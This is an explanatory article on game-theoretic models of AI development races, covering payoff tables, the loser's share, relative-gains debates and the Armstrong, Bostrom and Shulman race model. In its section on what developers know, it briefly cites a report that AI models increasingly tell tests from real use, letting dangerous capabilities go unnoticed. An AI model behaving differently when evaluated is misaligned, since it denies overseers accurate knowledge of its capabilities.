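# Payoff structures and incentives in AI development races

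## What a model of an AI race contains

An AI development race is a competition in which several developers (companies, laboratories or states) each try to build a powerful AI system before their rivals do, and each can move faster by taking less care. Winning usually means building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level, or superintelligence, which is far beyond that level. Economists, political scientists and AI safety researchers study these races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Much of their work is motivated by the worry that developers who would all prefer a slow and careful race may still end up in a fast and careless one. Whether that happens depends largely on the payoff structure, which is what each developer gets if it wins, if a rival wins, and if the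 winning system causes a disaster.

The most visible competitors in late 2026 are four American companies, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They released 12 large models between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 over the year to that point, by the count in Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The American companies describe the prize differently. Anthropic's IPO prospectus implies a market of $40 trillion, the company's estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, puts more emphasis on position. He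 told the *Financial Times* that "being at the frontier is priority zero", as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Amodei (2026) also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* lists commercial, national and human stakes.

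### The parts

A model of an AI race must specify who the developers are, what they choose, how their choices determine who wins, what each outcome is worth to them, how likely a disaster is and whom it harms, and what each developer knows when it chooses.

The developers may be two firms, many firms or two states. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when more firms share the same total resources, more of those resources go to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Many models are symmetric, meaning that all developers have the same ability, resources, payoffs and information. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead has a frontrunner and a laggard. It includes a capability gap, the difference in ability or progress between the two, because a state that is ahead can risk a pause, while a state trying to catch up perhaps cannot.

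Developers choose some mixture of speed and care. In the simplest models they have two options, while other models allow finer choices. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms each set a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide a limited budget between speed and safety.

All of these set-ups assume that care slows development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. There is also some direct evidence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that in November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. He calls this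 pacing, which means deliberately developing more slowly than one could so that safety work keeps up. Six weeks is a lot if leads last only a few months. But Amodei also argues that care attracts talent, which may offset some of the delay. He writes that recruits choose Anthropic for its safety practices, and that rival companies take an interest in those practices once they learn why they lost the candidate. He still describes the commercial race to the bottom as "very real". A model in which care only slows a developer down leaves out any gains in staff and reputation, and so probably overstates the temptation to cut corners, though nobody seems to know by how much.

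The next part is a rule that turns choices into a winner. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a track on which, in each round, a company moves forward one step if it plays Safe and one and a half if it plays Unsafe. After a hidden number of rounds, the company in front takes the final prize, even if it leads by only half a step, and companies tied for the lead split it. Other models use a contest success function, a formula that turns the developers' efforts or arrival dates into their chances of winning. A common version divides a developer's own effort by the total effort, so a developer who puts in three units against a rival's one wins three times in four. These rules differ in decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lottery that ignored effort would have no decisiveness, and the track has about as much as a rule can have.

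A payoff is a number representing how much a developer values an outcome. It need not be money, and AI companies say they have other goals too. The winner's payoff gets most of the attention, but a model also needs the loser's share, which is what a developer receives when a rival wins safely, as a fraction of the winner's payoff.

A model of an AI race also includes a risk of disaster. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, the risk is private. Each Unsafe choice raises the chance that the company that made it suffers a setback, but doesn't harm its rivals. Most writing about AGI concerns a worse risk, a shared hazard that one developer's conduct creates and all developers bear. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds its race around such a hazard. The danger can also change over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it depends on how far the leading firm's capability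 exceeds a safety threshold. This threshold represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, and it rises at a fixed rate, more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed.

Finally, the theorist decides whether each developer knows how far its rivals have got, when the race will end, and how dangerous the technology is. A developer may not know even the risks of its own system. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

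### Two developers and a prize of 100

In a small example that combines these parts, two equally able developers each choose Careful or Fast once, without seeing the other's choice. Winning safely is worth 100. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one chooses Fast, that one wins 80% of the time. The contest success function above gives these probabilities when Fast counts as four units of effort and Careful as one. A Careful winner never causes a disaster, but a Fast winner causes one 20% of the time, which leaves both developers with 0. The loser's share is zero, so the loser gets 0 even without a disaster.

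Since the outcomes are uncertain, each payoff is an average over them, equal to the chance of winning, times the chance that the winning system is safe, times 100.

- If both are Careful, each gets 0.5 × 1 × 100 = 50.
- If one is Fast and the other Careful, the Fast developer gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64, and the Careful one gets 0.2 × 1 × 100 = 20.
- If both are Fast, each gets 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40.

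In the table, developer A picks the row and developer B picks the column. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is Careful** | 50, 50 | 20, 64 |
| **A is Fast** | 64, 20 | 40, 40 |

A developer's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what its rivals do. If B is Careful, A gets 50 from Careful and 64 from Fast. If B is Fast, A gets 20 from Careful and 40 from Fast. Fast is therefore A's best reply whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both choose Fast and each gets 40.

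That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which each developer's choice is a best reply to the other's. It is the only one in this game. Both developers choosing Careful is not an equilibrium, because either could switch to Fast and raise its payoff from 50 to 64. Yet both would prefer getting 50 each by choosing Careful to getting 40 each at the equilibrium. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

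The missing 10 is lost to the risk of disaster. When both are Fast, neither has a speed advantage, so each has a 50% chance of winning, just as when both are Careful. But the chance of disaster rises from zero to 20%.

Neither developer has made a mistake or is reckless by temperament. Talking would not help them much either. If they promise each other to be Careful, each still gains 14 by breaking the promise if the other keeps it, and 20 if the other breaks it, so the promise needs outside enforcement. Both developers would gain if a regulator enforced a ban on Fast, which may be part of why companies in a race sometimes ask for rules. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about the real industry in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, where he says a firm may support common constraints because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to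 keep up.

A developer that moves from Fast to Careful while its rival stays Fast also does worse in the table, dropping from 40 to 20. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to see his own position in roughly these terms. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), which relays an account in The Information, reports that he told staff in October that OpenAI could not give up its competitive advantage while it waited for everyone to agree. This is evidence of how one executive describes the game, but it doesn't show that the payoffs really have this shape.

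### What a model of this kind can establish

Models of AI races borrow from three older families of models. Economists built patent-race models to study how much firms spend on research when the first to invent gets exclusive rights to the invention. They built contest models to study lobbying, litigation and other rivalries in which people put in effort to improve their chance of winning a prize. Scholars of international conflict built arms-race models to explain why states keep adding weapons when each state's security depends on its rival's weapons.

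These models can prove only conditional statements, of the form "if the developers, choices and payoffs are like this, then this follows." The example proves that two developers can both choose Fast although both prefer the careful race, even without malice, ignorance or bad luck. Sensible developers who understand the danger may therefore still fail to avoid it, but the example does not prove that they will. Suppose a lone Fast developer wins only 55% of the time instead of 80%. It now gets 0.55 × 0.8 × 100 = 44, which is less than the 50 it would get by staying Careful. A Careful developer facing a Fast rival gets 45, more than the 40 it would get by also choosing Fast. Careful is now the best reply to either choice, so the careless race disappears. The prize and the disaster risk are unchanged, but the conclusion reverses because the contest is less decisive.

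The size of the prize doesn't affect the best replies in this example. Replacing 100 with $40 trillion increases every payoff in proportion. AI developers may race because the stakes are enormous, as people often say, but that explanation requires a further assumption, for instance that going Fast costs something that a small prize would not repay.

Working through a model can also reveal conditions that are hard to see in a verbal argument. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each AI firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes direction at a critical number of firms. When there are few competitors, UChicago News explains, extra resources may improve safety because firms can devote some of them to it. Someone who wants to restrict computing power on safety grounds therefore also needs to consider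 market structure. RAND, the American policy research institute, presents its own model of a race to AGI as a way for policymakers to compare the outcomes of alternative strategies.

The numbers can't be derived, though. Nobody has measured the 80% or the 20%, or anything much like them, and Bengio and colleagues describe evidence on AI's risks as slow to emerge and difficult to assess. A model also can't show that real developers choose their best replies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests behaviour directly by having pairs of people choose between Safe and Unsafe development over repeated rounds, and attributes part of their behaviour to fear of falling behind.

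A model at least makes it easy to see which assumptions are worth disputing. In the example, a good candidate is the assumption that the loser's share is zero. A developer that loses gets nothing whether its rival wins safely or its rival's system ruins them both, so it has no stake in whether the rival is careful. This is odd, since the disaster would ruin the loser too, and the calculation changes if a rival's safe success is worth something to the loser.

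## When the payoff depends on relative standing

A developer that gets 100 for winning and 0 for losing has a relative payoff, meaning one that depends on how it does against its rivals. An absolute payoff depends only on the developer's own result. A company with an absolute payoff would earn the same from a given model whether its rivals had a better one or none at all. Few AI companies are in that position. Relative standing can affect a payoff in several ways, and some of them give developers much stronger reasons to hurry than others do.

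### Four ways to reward a lead

The simplest is winner takes all, where the developer in front gets the whole prize and the others get nothing, however close they came.

A model can also assign a fixed payoff to each rank. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives a developer a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage and lies between 0 and 1. The winner takes all when W is 1, and the two places are equally good when W is 0. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives the second mover a share S of the market and the leader 1 − S, with S expected to be close to zero for AGI. S works as a prize for second place rather than as an ordinary market share, because it stays the same however close the race is.

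Under a proportional share, each developer's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort, so a close second receives almost as much as the leader. A developer that puts in three units of effort against a rival's one receives 75 out of 100 for certain, instead of the 75% chance of receiving all 100 that it would have under the common contest success function.

Finally, a developer may value its own result minus a weight times its rival's. With a weight of zero, the payoff is absolute. With a weight of one, the developer cares only about the size of its lead. With a weight above one, it would give up a unit of its own progress to set its rival back by one.

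The table compares these rules for a developer whose system reaches a capability of 60, against rivals at three levels. The whole prize is 100, the rank prizes are 70 and 30, and the weight is one half.

| What the developer receives | Rival at 40 | Rival at 58 | Rival at 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute payoff | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Winner takes all | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Prizes by rank | 70 | 70 | 30 |
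| Proportional share | 60 | 50.8 | 49.2 |
| Own result minus half the rival's | 40 | 31 | 29 |

Under winner takes all and prizes by rank, the rival's climb from 40 to 58 doesn't change the developer's payoff. The next four points take the rival past the developer and reduce that payoff by 100 under winner takes all and by 40 under prizes by rank. Under the proportional share and the weighted difference, every point the rival gains lowers the developer's payoff, but being overtaken makes little extra difference. Developers who are nearly level therefore have far more at stake when the payoff depends on rank.

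### Giving the loser a stake

The example with a prize of 100 was a winner-takes-all race. It becomes a race with prizes by rank if a developer gets L when its rival wins safely. A disaster still leaves both with 0, and the other numbers don't change. Each payoff gains one term, L times the chance that the rival wins safely.

- If both are Careful, each gets 50 + 0.5L.
- If one is Fast and the other Careful, the Fast developer gets 64 + 0.2L, since it loses 20% of the time to a rival that is always safe. The Careful one gets 20 + 0.64L, since it loses 80% of the time to a rival that is safe 80% of the time.
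- If both are Fast, each gets 40 + 0.4L.

Against a Careful rival, Fast is the better reply when 64 + 0.2L > 50 + 0.5L, which is true when L is below about 46.7. Against a Fast rival, Fast is the better reply when 40 + 0.4L > 20 + 0.64L, which is true when L is below about 83.3.

If L is below 46.7, then, Fast is the best reply whatever the rival does, and the race is the same prisoner's dilemma as before. If L is above 83.3, Careful is always the best reply. In between, each choice is the best reply to itself, so there are two equilibria, one with both developers Careful and one with both Fast. The payoffs when L is 60 look like this:

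| | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is Careful** | 80, 80 | 58.4, 76 |
| **A is Fast** | 76, 58.4 | 64, 64 |

Talking helps more in this game than in the original one. A developer that believes its rival's promise to be Careful now wants to keep its own promise, even without enforcement. With these payoffs, though, Careful is the better choice only if the developer thinks there is at least a 58% chance that its rival will be Careful too. Two developers who would both keep a promise can therefore still end up in the fast race because neither is sure enough of the other.

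The exact thresholds depend on the invented 80% and 20%, but the tradeoff behind them would remain with other numbers. Every safe outcome gives a developer at least L, and winning safely adds the gap between 100 and L. Going Fast raises the chance of winning safely but lowers the chance of a safe outcome of any kind, so it raises a developer's expected payoff when the gap is large enough compared with L. Against a Careful rival, the chance of winning safely rises from 50% to 64%, and the chance of any safe outcome falls from 100% to 84%. Against a Fast rival, the chance of winning safely rises from 20% to 40%, and the chance of any safe outcome falls by only 4 points, because the rival alone would already cause a disaster 16% of the time.

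Scaling every payoff up together still changes nothing, but raising the winner's payoff from 100 to 200 while the loser still gets 60 makes Fast the best choice whatever the other developer does. Raising the winner's payoff from 100 to 200 and the loser's from 0 to 100 makes the race safer, because when both developers are Careful, neither gains by switching strategy any more. We therefore can't predict much about how hard companies will race from a figure like the $40 trillion in Anthropic's prospectus without knowing how much of the market the second-place company could expect to keep.

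If the loser's payoff comes out of a fixed total of 100, as the follower's share does in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, each unit the loser gains is one the winner loses. The gap between them therefore shrinks by two units, and the thresholds fall to about 31.8 and 45.5. Ordinary competition for customers could move money from the winner to the loser, and so could an agreement to share winnings. In their influential race model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman use one minus the loser's share, which they call enmity.

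### The spread between prizes

Labour economists had a purer version of this result decades earlier. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked why a company might pay people by their rank among colleagues instead of by how much they produce. In their model two workers each invest in skill, at a cost that rises more and more steeply. A worker's output is skill plus luck, and whoever produces more takes the first prize, by whatever margin. Since each worker is sure of at least the second prize, extra skill can only buy a better chance at the difference between the two. Each worker stops investing where

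cost of one more unit of skill = (first prize − second prize) × rise in the chance of winning from one more unit.

The last term is the contest's decisiveness, which shrinks as luck plays a larger part. Investment depends on the gap between the prizes but not on their level, so prizes of 1,000 and 900 produce as much investment as prizes of 100 and 0. The level affects only whether anyone wants to enter. If the cost rises with the square of skill, raising the second prize from 0 to 60 while the first stays at 100 cuts investment by 60%.

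The developers in the example don't quite behave like this, because they gain speed by accepting a higher risk of disaster, which would destroy the loser's prize as well as the winner's. Workers compete by spending effort or money, which leaves the prizes unchanged. With payoffs of 1,000 and 900, both developers would be Careful, but two workers would compete as hard as before. A real race involves both spending and a risk of disaster. If both prizes grow tenfold and the cost of chips and staff doesn't, it makes sense to spend far more on winning, so enormous stakes explain heavy spending better than they explain carelessness.

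Paying by rank isn't wasteful in itself. Lazear and Rosen prove that when workers are indifferent to risk, a tournament with the right gap between the winner's and loser's pay leads them to invest as much as they would under a piece rate, an absolute payoff of a fixed sum for each unit of output. They add that a company could get the same effort without a rival by paying a bonus for beating a fixed standard. Effort depends on how much more success pays than failure, whether success means beating a colleague or meeting the standard.

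AI races differ from the workplace model in two ways, however. An employer chooses the spread, and one that sets it too wide gets excessive investment and loses its workers to a company with a narrower spread, but nobody chooses the spread in a race to AGI. The workers in the model also can't choose how risky their output is, whereas risk is the main thing a developer chooses when it goes Fast.

### Does caring about position cause racing?

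Besides the claim about prizes, people often claim that developers race because they care about being ahead of one another, and would stop if they cared only about their own results. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a version of this claim that is explicit enough to check. The paper considers two competing economies and applies the same reasoning to AI laboratories. Its argument has five steps.

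1. Each side values its own AI capability minus a weight times its rival's capability. They write the weight as ψ (the Greek letter psi) and assume that it is above zero.
2. Work on alignment slows the growth of capability.
3. A side that slows down for safety while its rival carries on therefore loses relative security.
4. The sides do not cooperate, so each takes the other's conduct as given.
5. Each side therefore cuts alignment to the minimum it can manage, which is less than would be best for the world.

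The conclusion follows, but it doesn't depend on the weight. If going Fast gives a side 10 units of capability, being Careful gives it 6, and its rival is Fast and so has 10, then a side with a weight of zero, which doesn't care about its rival at all, compares 10 with 6. With a weight of one half it compares 5 with 1, and with a weight of two it compares −10 with −14. Fast is better by 4 every time. The rival's capability is the same whichever option the side picks, so the formula subtracts the same amount from both and the best reply doesn't change.

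The formula counts capability and leaves out the harm from misaligned AI, so safety work only reduces the payoff. Catalini and colleagues explicitly assume that relative capability counts for more than absolute safety in a geopolitical contest, because the danger of domination by an opponent is immediate while the danger from misalignment lies in the future. Their whole argument depends on this assumption about how governments rank the two dangers. Evidence about governments could support or undermine it, but showing that governments are rivals would not be enough to establish it.

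The weight does affect how much the two sides regret the outcome. Each gets 10 minus 10ψ when both are Fast and 6 minus 6ψ when both are Careful. If the weight is below one, both sides prefer the fast race. If it is above one, both would rather go slowly but can't reach that outcome, and the formula on its own produces the prisoner's dilemma that Catalini and colleagues describe. With a smaller weight, the dilemma has to come from the harm from misalignment, which the formula doesn't include.

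Things are different when a developer's speed affects its rival's payoff, as it does in a contest where one developer's win is the other's loss. In the example with prizes 100 and L, a developer that subtracts ψ times its rival's payoff from its own values winning at 100 − ψL and losing at L − 100ψ. Subtracting the rival's payoff makes winning a little less valuable if the loser's share is large, and makes losing much worse. This affects the race in the same way as lowering the loser's share, so the thresholds rise accordingly.

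| Weight on the rival's payoff | Fast is always best if L is below | Careful is always best if L is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7 | 83.3 |
| 0.25 | 64.2 | 89.7 |
| 0.5 | 78.4 | 94.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

When L is 60, two developers who ignore each other's payoffs can settle on a careful race. They can't if each subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own, a weight of one half. At a weight of one, Fast is the best reply for any L below 100, and neither developer regrets the fast race, because a disaster that ruins both leaves neither behind. This bleak result requires a developer that cares only about its lead.

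So rivalry causes racing when the parties are competing for something only one of them can have, but it need not when each is building its own capability separately. Real developers do some of both. A laboratory that hires a rival's best researchers, or wins customers whose fees would have funded the rival's next model, raises its own capability and lowers the rival's, and it has an extra reason to do so if it cares about relative standing. But if a faster release gives a rival something to copy, speed raises the rival's capability, and a developer that cares about relative standing has a reason to hold back.

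### The dispute over relative gains

Scholars of international relations debated much the same question for years before anyone applied it to AI. Realists, who stress that states have no authority above them and must protect themselves, said states worry about relative gains, meaning who gets more out of a deal. Liberals said states mostly pursue absolute gains and will cooperate whenever cooperation leaves them better off.

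Joseph Grieco made the realist case in 1988. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) quotes him as saying that a state will turn down or leave an arrangement if its partners are gaining more, even if it would gain a lot. Grieco also defined a state's utility as its own payoff minus k times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own, where k measures the state's sensitivity to gaps.

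Lieshout objects that Grieco's formula is milder than Grieco's verbal rule. In Lieshout's example, a state expects 25 from an arrangement that will give its partner 60. By the verbal rule, the state refuses because the partner gets 35 more. By the formula, with k at 0.7, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so it joins. One can extend this point, because the formula ranks deals in the same order as the state's own payoff minus ψ times the partner's, where ψ = k/(1 + k). A k of 0.7 gives a ψ of about 0.41, and ψ stays below one however large k gets, so a state that follows the formula would always accept a deal in which both sides gain equally.

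Lieshout also complains that Grieco ignores the status quo. A state may hate that an ally will gain more from their alliance and still join because the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Likewise, a developer considering an agreement to slow down should compare it with the race that would otherwise take place. In the original example with L at zero, that race gives each developer 40. Suppose an agreement is worth 45 to one developer and 55 to the other. It fails Grieco's verbal test for the first developer, but under his formula that developer accepts as long as its k is below 0.5.

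Grieco's formula can favor racing where that of Catalini and colleagues does not, because it rewards a state for widening its own lead and so counts each unit of the state's own payoff 1 + k times. This makes no difference if the payoff contains nothing else. But suppose going Fast gains a developer 4 extra units of capability, and the developer separately subtracts 5 for the danger. Under the formula with ψ, it stays Careful at any weight, since 4 is less than 5. Under Grieco's, with k at one half, the extra capability is worth 6 and it goes Fast. Whether a preference for being ahead causes racing can therefore depend on the exact formula, and nobody has measured developers' preferences finely enough to choose between these two.

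Robert Powell thought in 1991 that realists and liberals were arguing about the wrong thing, according to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay that draws on his work. The two camps assumed different preferences for states and then debated which assumption was better, which evidence about behaviour can't easily settle. Powell compared this with the way economists study firms. They assume that a firm wants profit under both monopoly and perfect competition, and they explain its different behaviour by its circumstances. According to the essay, Powell added in a later article that realists and liberals had mistaken an effect for a cause. How much a state minds a rival's gains depends on how dangerous those gains are to it, for instance on whether attack is easier than defence, so a theory should explain the worry rather than assume it.

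This seems right to me as a rule for modelling, and it applies well here. A low L and a high ψ can produce the same race, but describing the race in terms of L draws attention to things somebody might change, such as what a winner could do to a loser.

The essay makes two more points relevant to AI races. When parties divide a fixed good, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the prize itself can make payoffs relative even if neither side is motivated by rivalry. And if one side can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because there may be no later round in which to reward restraint or punish the lack of it.

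Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that states might seek relative gains and asked how much difference this would make. He found that the concern makes cooperation between two states harder and helps to justify treating their relations as a prisoner's dilemma, but that it matters much less if the underlying situation isn't already a prisoner's dilemma. In the example, too, the effect depends on the underlying payoffs. With L at 60, where a careful race is possible but fragile, a weight of about 0.19 on the rival's payoff is enough to break it. With L at 90, a developer gains by breaking away from a Careful rival only once the weight reaches about 0.75.

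Snidal also finds that relative gains matter less when there are more than two competitors. For example, suppose a deal gives one party 4 and its partner 6, and each party cares only about its own gain minus the average gain of its rivals. If the partner is the only rival, the party that gets 4 ends up 2 behind, so it refuses. If there is also a third party that gains nothing, the rivals' average gain is 3, and the deal puts the party that gets 4 ahead by 1. With ten rivals, the average is 0.6 and that party ends up 3.4 ahead, because its gain over the nine outsiders outweighs its loss to the partner.

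How far this helps with AI depends on whom the developers compare themselves with. Snidal's many-party case applies to four American companies that compare themselves with the whole field, but two governments that compare themselves only with each other are in the two-party case, however many other states have AI programmes. A larger field also does not make the race safer overall, given that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a higher risk of catastrophe when more firms share the same resources.

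### Positional goods

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term positional goods for things whose value depends on how they compare with what other people have, such as a top job or a house in the best street. Economic growth can give everyone a better house but can't put everyone in the best street. Robert Frank developed the idea in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), and one of his examples is close to the AI case. A worker may take a more dangerous job for higher pay to move up relative to the neighbours. If the neighbours do the same, they all end up in the same relative position as before but in more danger, so they may all welcome a safety rule that none of them would follow alone.

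Being first to build AGI is a positional good in this sense, but much of the income from AI is not, because several companies can profit at once. Catalini and colleagues expect positional goods to become more important as AI makes other things cheap, with people paying extra for live theatre or handmade goods because machines can't make more of them. If the loser of the race wanted status or security, an abundant economy could therefore raise its income a great deal without giving it what it was racing for.

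## The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016), presents the race model that most later work builds on. The model uses one number, called enmity and written e, for everything a developer minds about losing, whether that is lost income, lost status or fear of what the winner might do. Enmity equals one minus the loser's share. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) still cites the paper for the point that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also make the more surprising claim that the race becomes more dangerous as developers learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

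### The set-up

The race has n developers. Each has a capability c, drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The developer with the highest score, c − s, builds AI first. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Suppose one developer has a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.8, and its rival has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.4. Their scores are 0.4 and 0.5, so the less able developer wins, and there is a 60% chance of disaster.

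A developer gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. With e at 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and with e at 1 a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an e of 0.4 makes a rival's win 40% as bad as a disaster. They add that the disaster need not be the end of the world, since an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology would also leave every firm with nothing.

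The size of µ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A developer that abandons all precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 10, two developers differ in capability by 3.3 on average, so the extra point seldom decides the race. If µ is 0.1, the extra point outweighs any difference in capability. A higher µ lowers the risk whatever the developers know, and as µ approaches zero the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think that the technology largely determines µ, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which skipping precautions gains little.

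### When nobody knows any capability

In the simplest case, developers know the range from 0 to µ but not where anyone, including themselves, falls in it. Since the developers are all in the same position, Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which every developer chooses the same s and wins with probability 1/n. Finding it means working out what one developer would gain and lose by being very slightly less careful.

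1. If it cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), its score rises by ε. It now wins the races in which the best rival would have beaten it by less than ε, so its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
2. Each of these extra wins is worth es. Winning safely pays 1 and a rival's safe win pays 1 − e, a difference of e, and either system is safe with probability s. The gain is therefore ε × es/µ.
3. In the 1/n of races that it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is now higher by ε. The loss is ε/n.
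4. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so es/µ = 1/n, which gives **s = µ/(en)**.

Safety can't exceed 1, so every developer is completely safe once µ reaches en. Below that point the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With two developers, full enmity and a µ of 1.5, each chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the risk is 25%.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that developers do not know their own capability was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. The assumption probably fits less well now that the leading companies release dozens of models a year and can see how they compare, although nobody can be sure which company is best placed to build AGI.

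### When each developer knows only its own capability

Now each developer knows its own capability, x, but only the range of its rivals' capabilities. It can choose its safety level based on x. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable developer always ends up with a higher score, so the most capable developer always wins. Their reason is that if greater capability didn't raise its score, a developer would do better to destroy part of that capability.

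1. A developer with capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹.
2. If it cuts its safety by ε, it also beats rivals who are slightly more capable than it is. Write s′ for the extra safety that comes with each extra unit of capability. Scores then rise by 1 − s′ per unit, so the developer now beats rivals with capabilities up to x + ε/(1 − s′).
3. The chance that the best rival lies in this narrow band is ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/((1 − s′)µⁿ⁻¹), and each of these extra wins is again worth es.
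4. The loss is ε times the chance of winning anyway, or ε(x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting the gain equal to the loss and cancelling leaves es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′).
5. Suppose that safety is a fixed multiple of capability, s = kx, so that s′ = k. The equation becomes ek(n − 1) = 1 − k, so k = 1/(en − e + 1) and **s = x/(en − e + 1)**, again with a maximum of 1.

With two developers and full enmity, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A developer with a capability of 0.4 is therefore only 20% safe. Because it rarely wins, it loses little by taking extra risk, and a small gain in speed raises its chance of winning by a large proportion. If µ is 1.5, the winner's capability averages 1, so the winner is 50% safe on average and the risk of disaster is 50%.

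That is double the risk when developers have no information. Strong developers do not take extra care to balance the weak ones' recklessness. A developer with the highest possible capability, 1.5, chooses a safety level of 0.75, the same level everyone chose in the first case, and all the others choose less. The same is true for any enmity up to 1, because en − e + 1 is never smaller than en.

### When everybody knows every capability

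If all the capabilities are public, only the leader and the runner-up matter. The leader wants to be as careful as it can while still finishing first, and how careful it can be depends on what the runner-up would do.

1. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake it only by making up the gap in capability, which means lowering its own safety to just under s − gap. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − gap.
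2. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s.
3. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when s − gap is more than (1 − e)s, which is true when s is more than gap/e.
4. The leader can't safely go above that level and has no reason to go below it, so **s = gap/e**, with a maximum of 1.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also work out the runner-up's safety level, which is (1 − e) times the leader's. The runner-up loses, so its carelessness never causes a disaster, but it stops the leader from being more careful. With full enmity and a gap of 0.3, the leader is 30% safe and the runner-up takes no precautions. With the same gap and an enmity of 0.5, the leader is 60% safe and the runner-up is 30% safe.

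Averaging over all the gaps that could arise gives the overall risk. The table collects the results for the three cases.

| What developers know | Winner's safety, up to 1 | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 once µ reaches en |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), or (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) once µ reaches en − e + 1 |
| Every capability | gap/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) once µ passes e |

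### Does information make the race more dangerous?

These are the risks for two developers at three settings.

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In the top row, each step towards more knowledge raises the risk. Armstrong and colleagues report this result in their abstract and call it an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from people knowing something true. More knowledge also lowers the developers' average payoffs. At these settings, the formula from Bova and colleagues gives each developer an average payoff equal to half the chance of a safe outcome. The payoff is 0.375 when nobody knows anything, 0.25 when each knows its own capability and 0.24 when everything is public. If both were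 completely safe, each would average 0.5.

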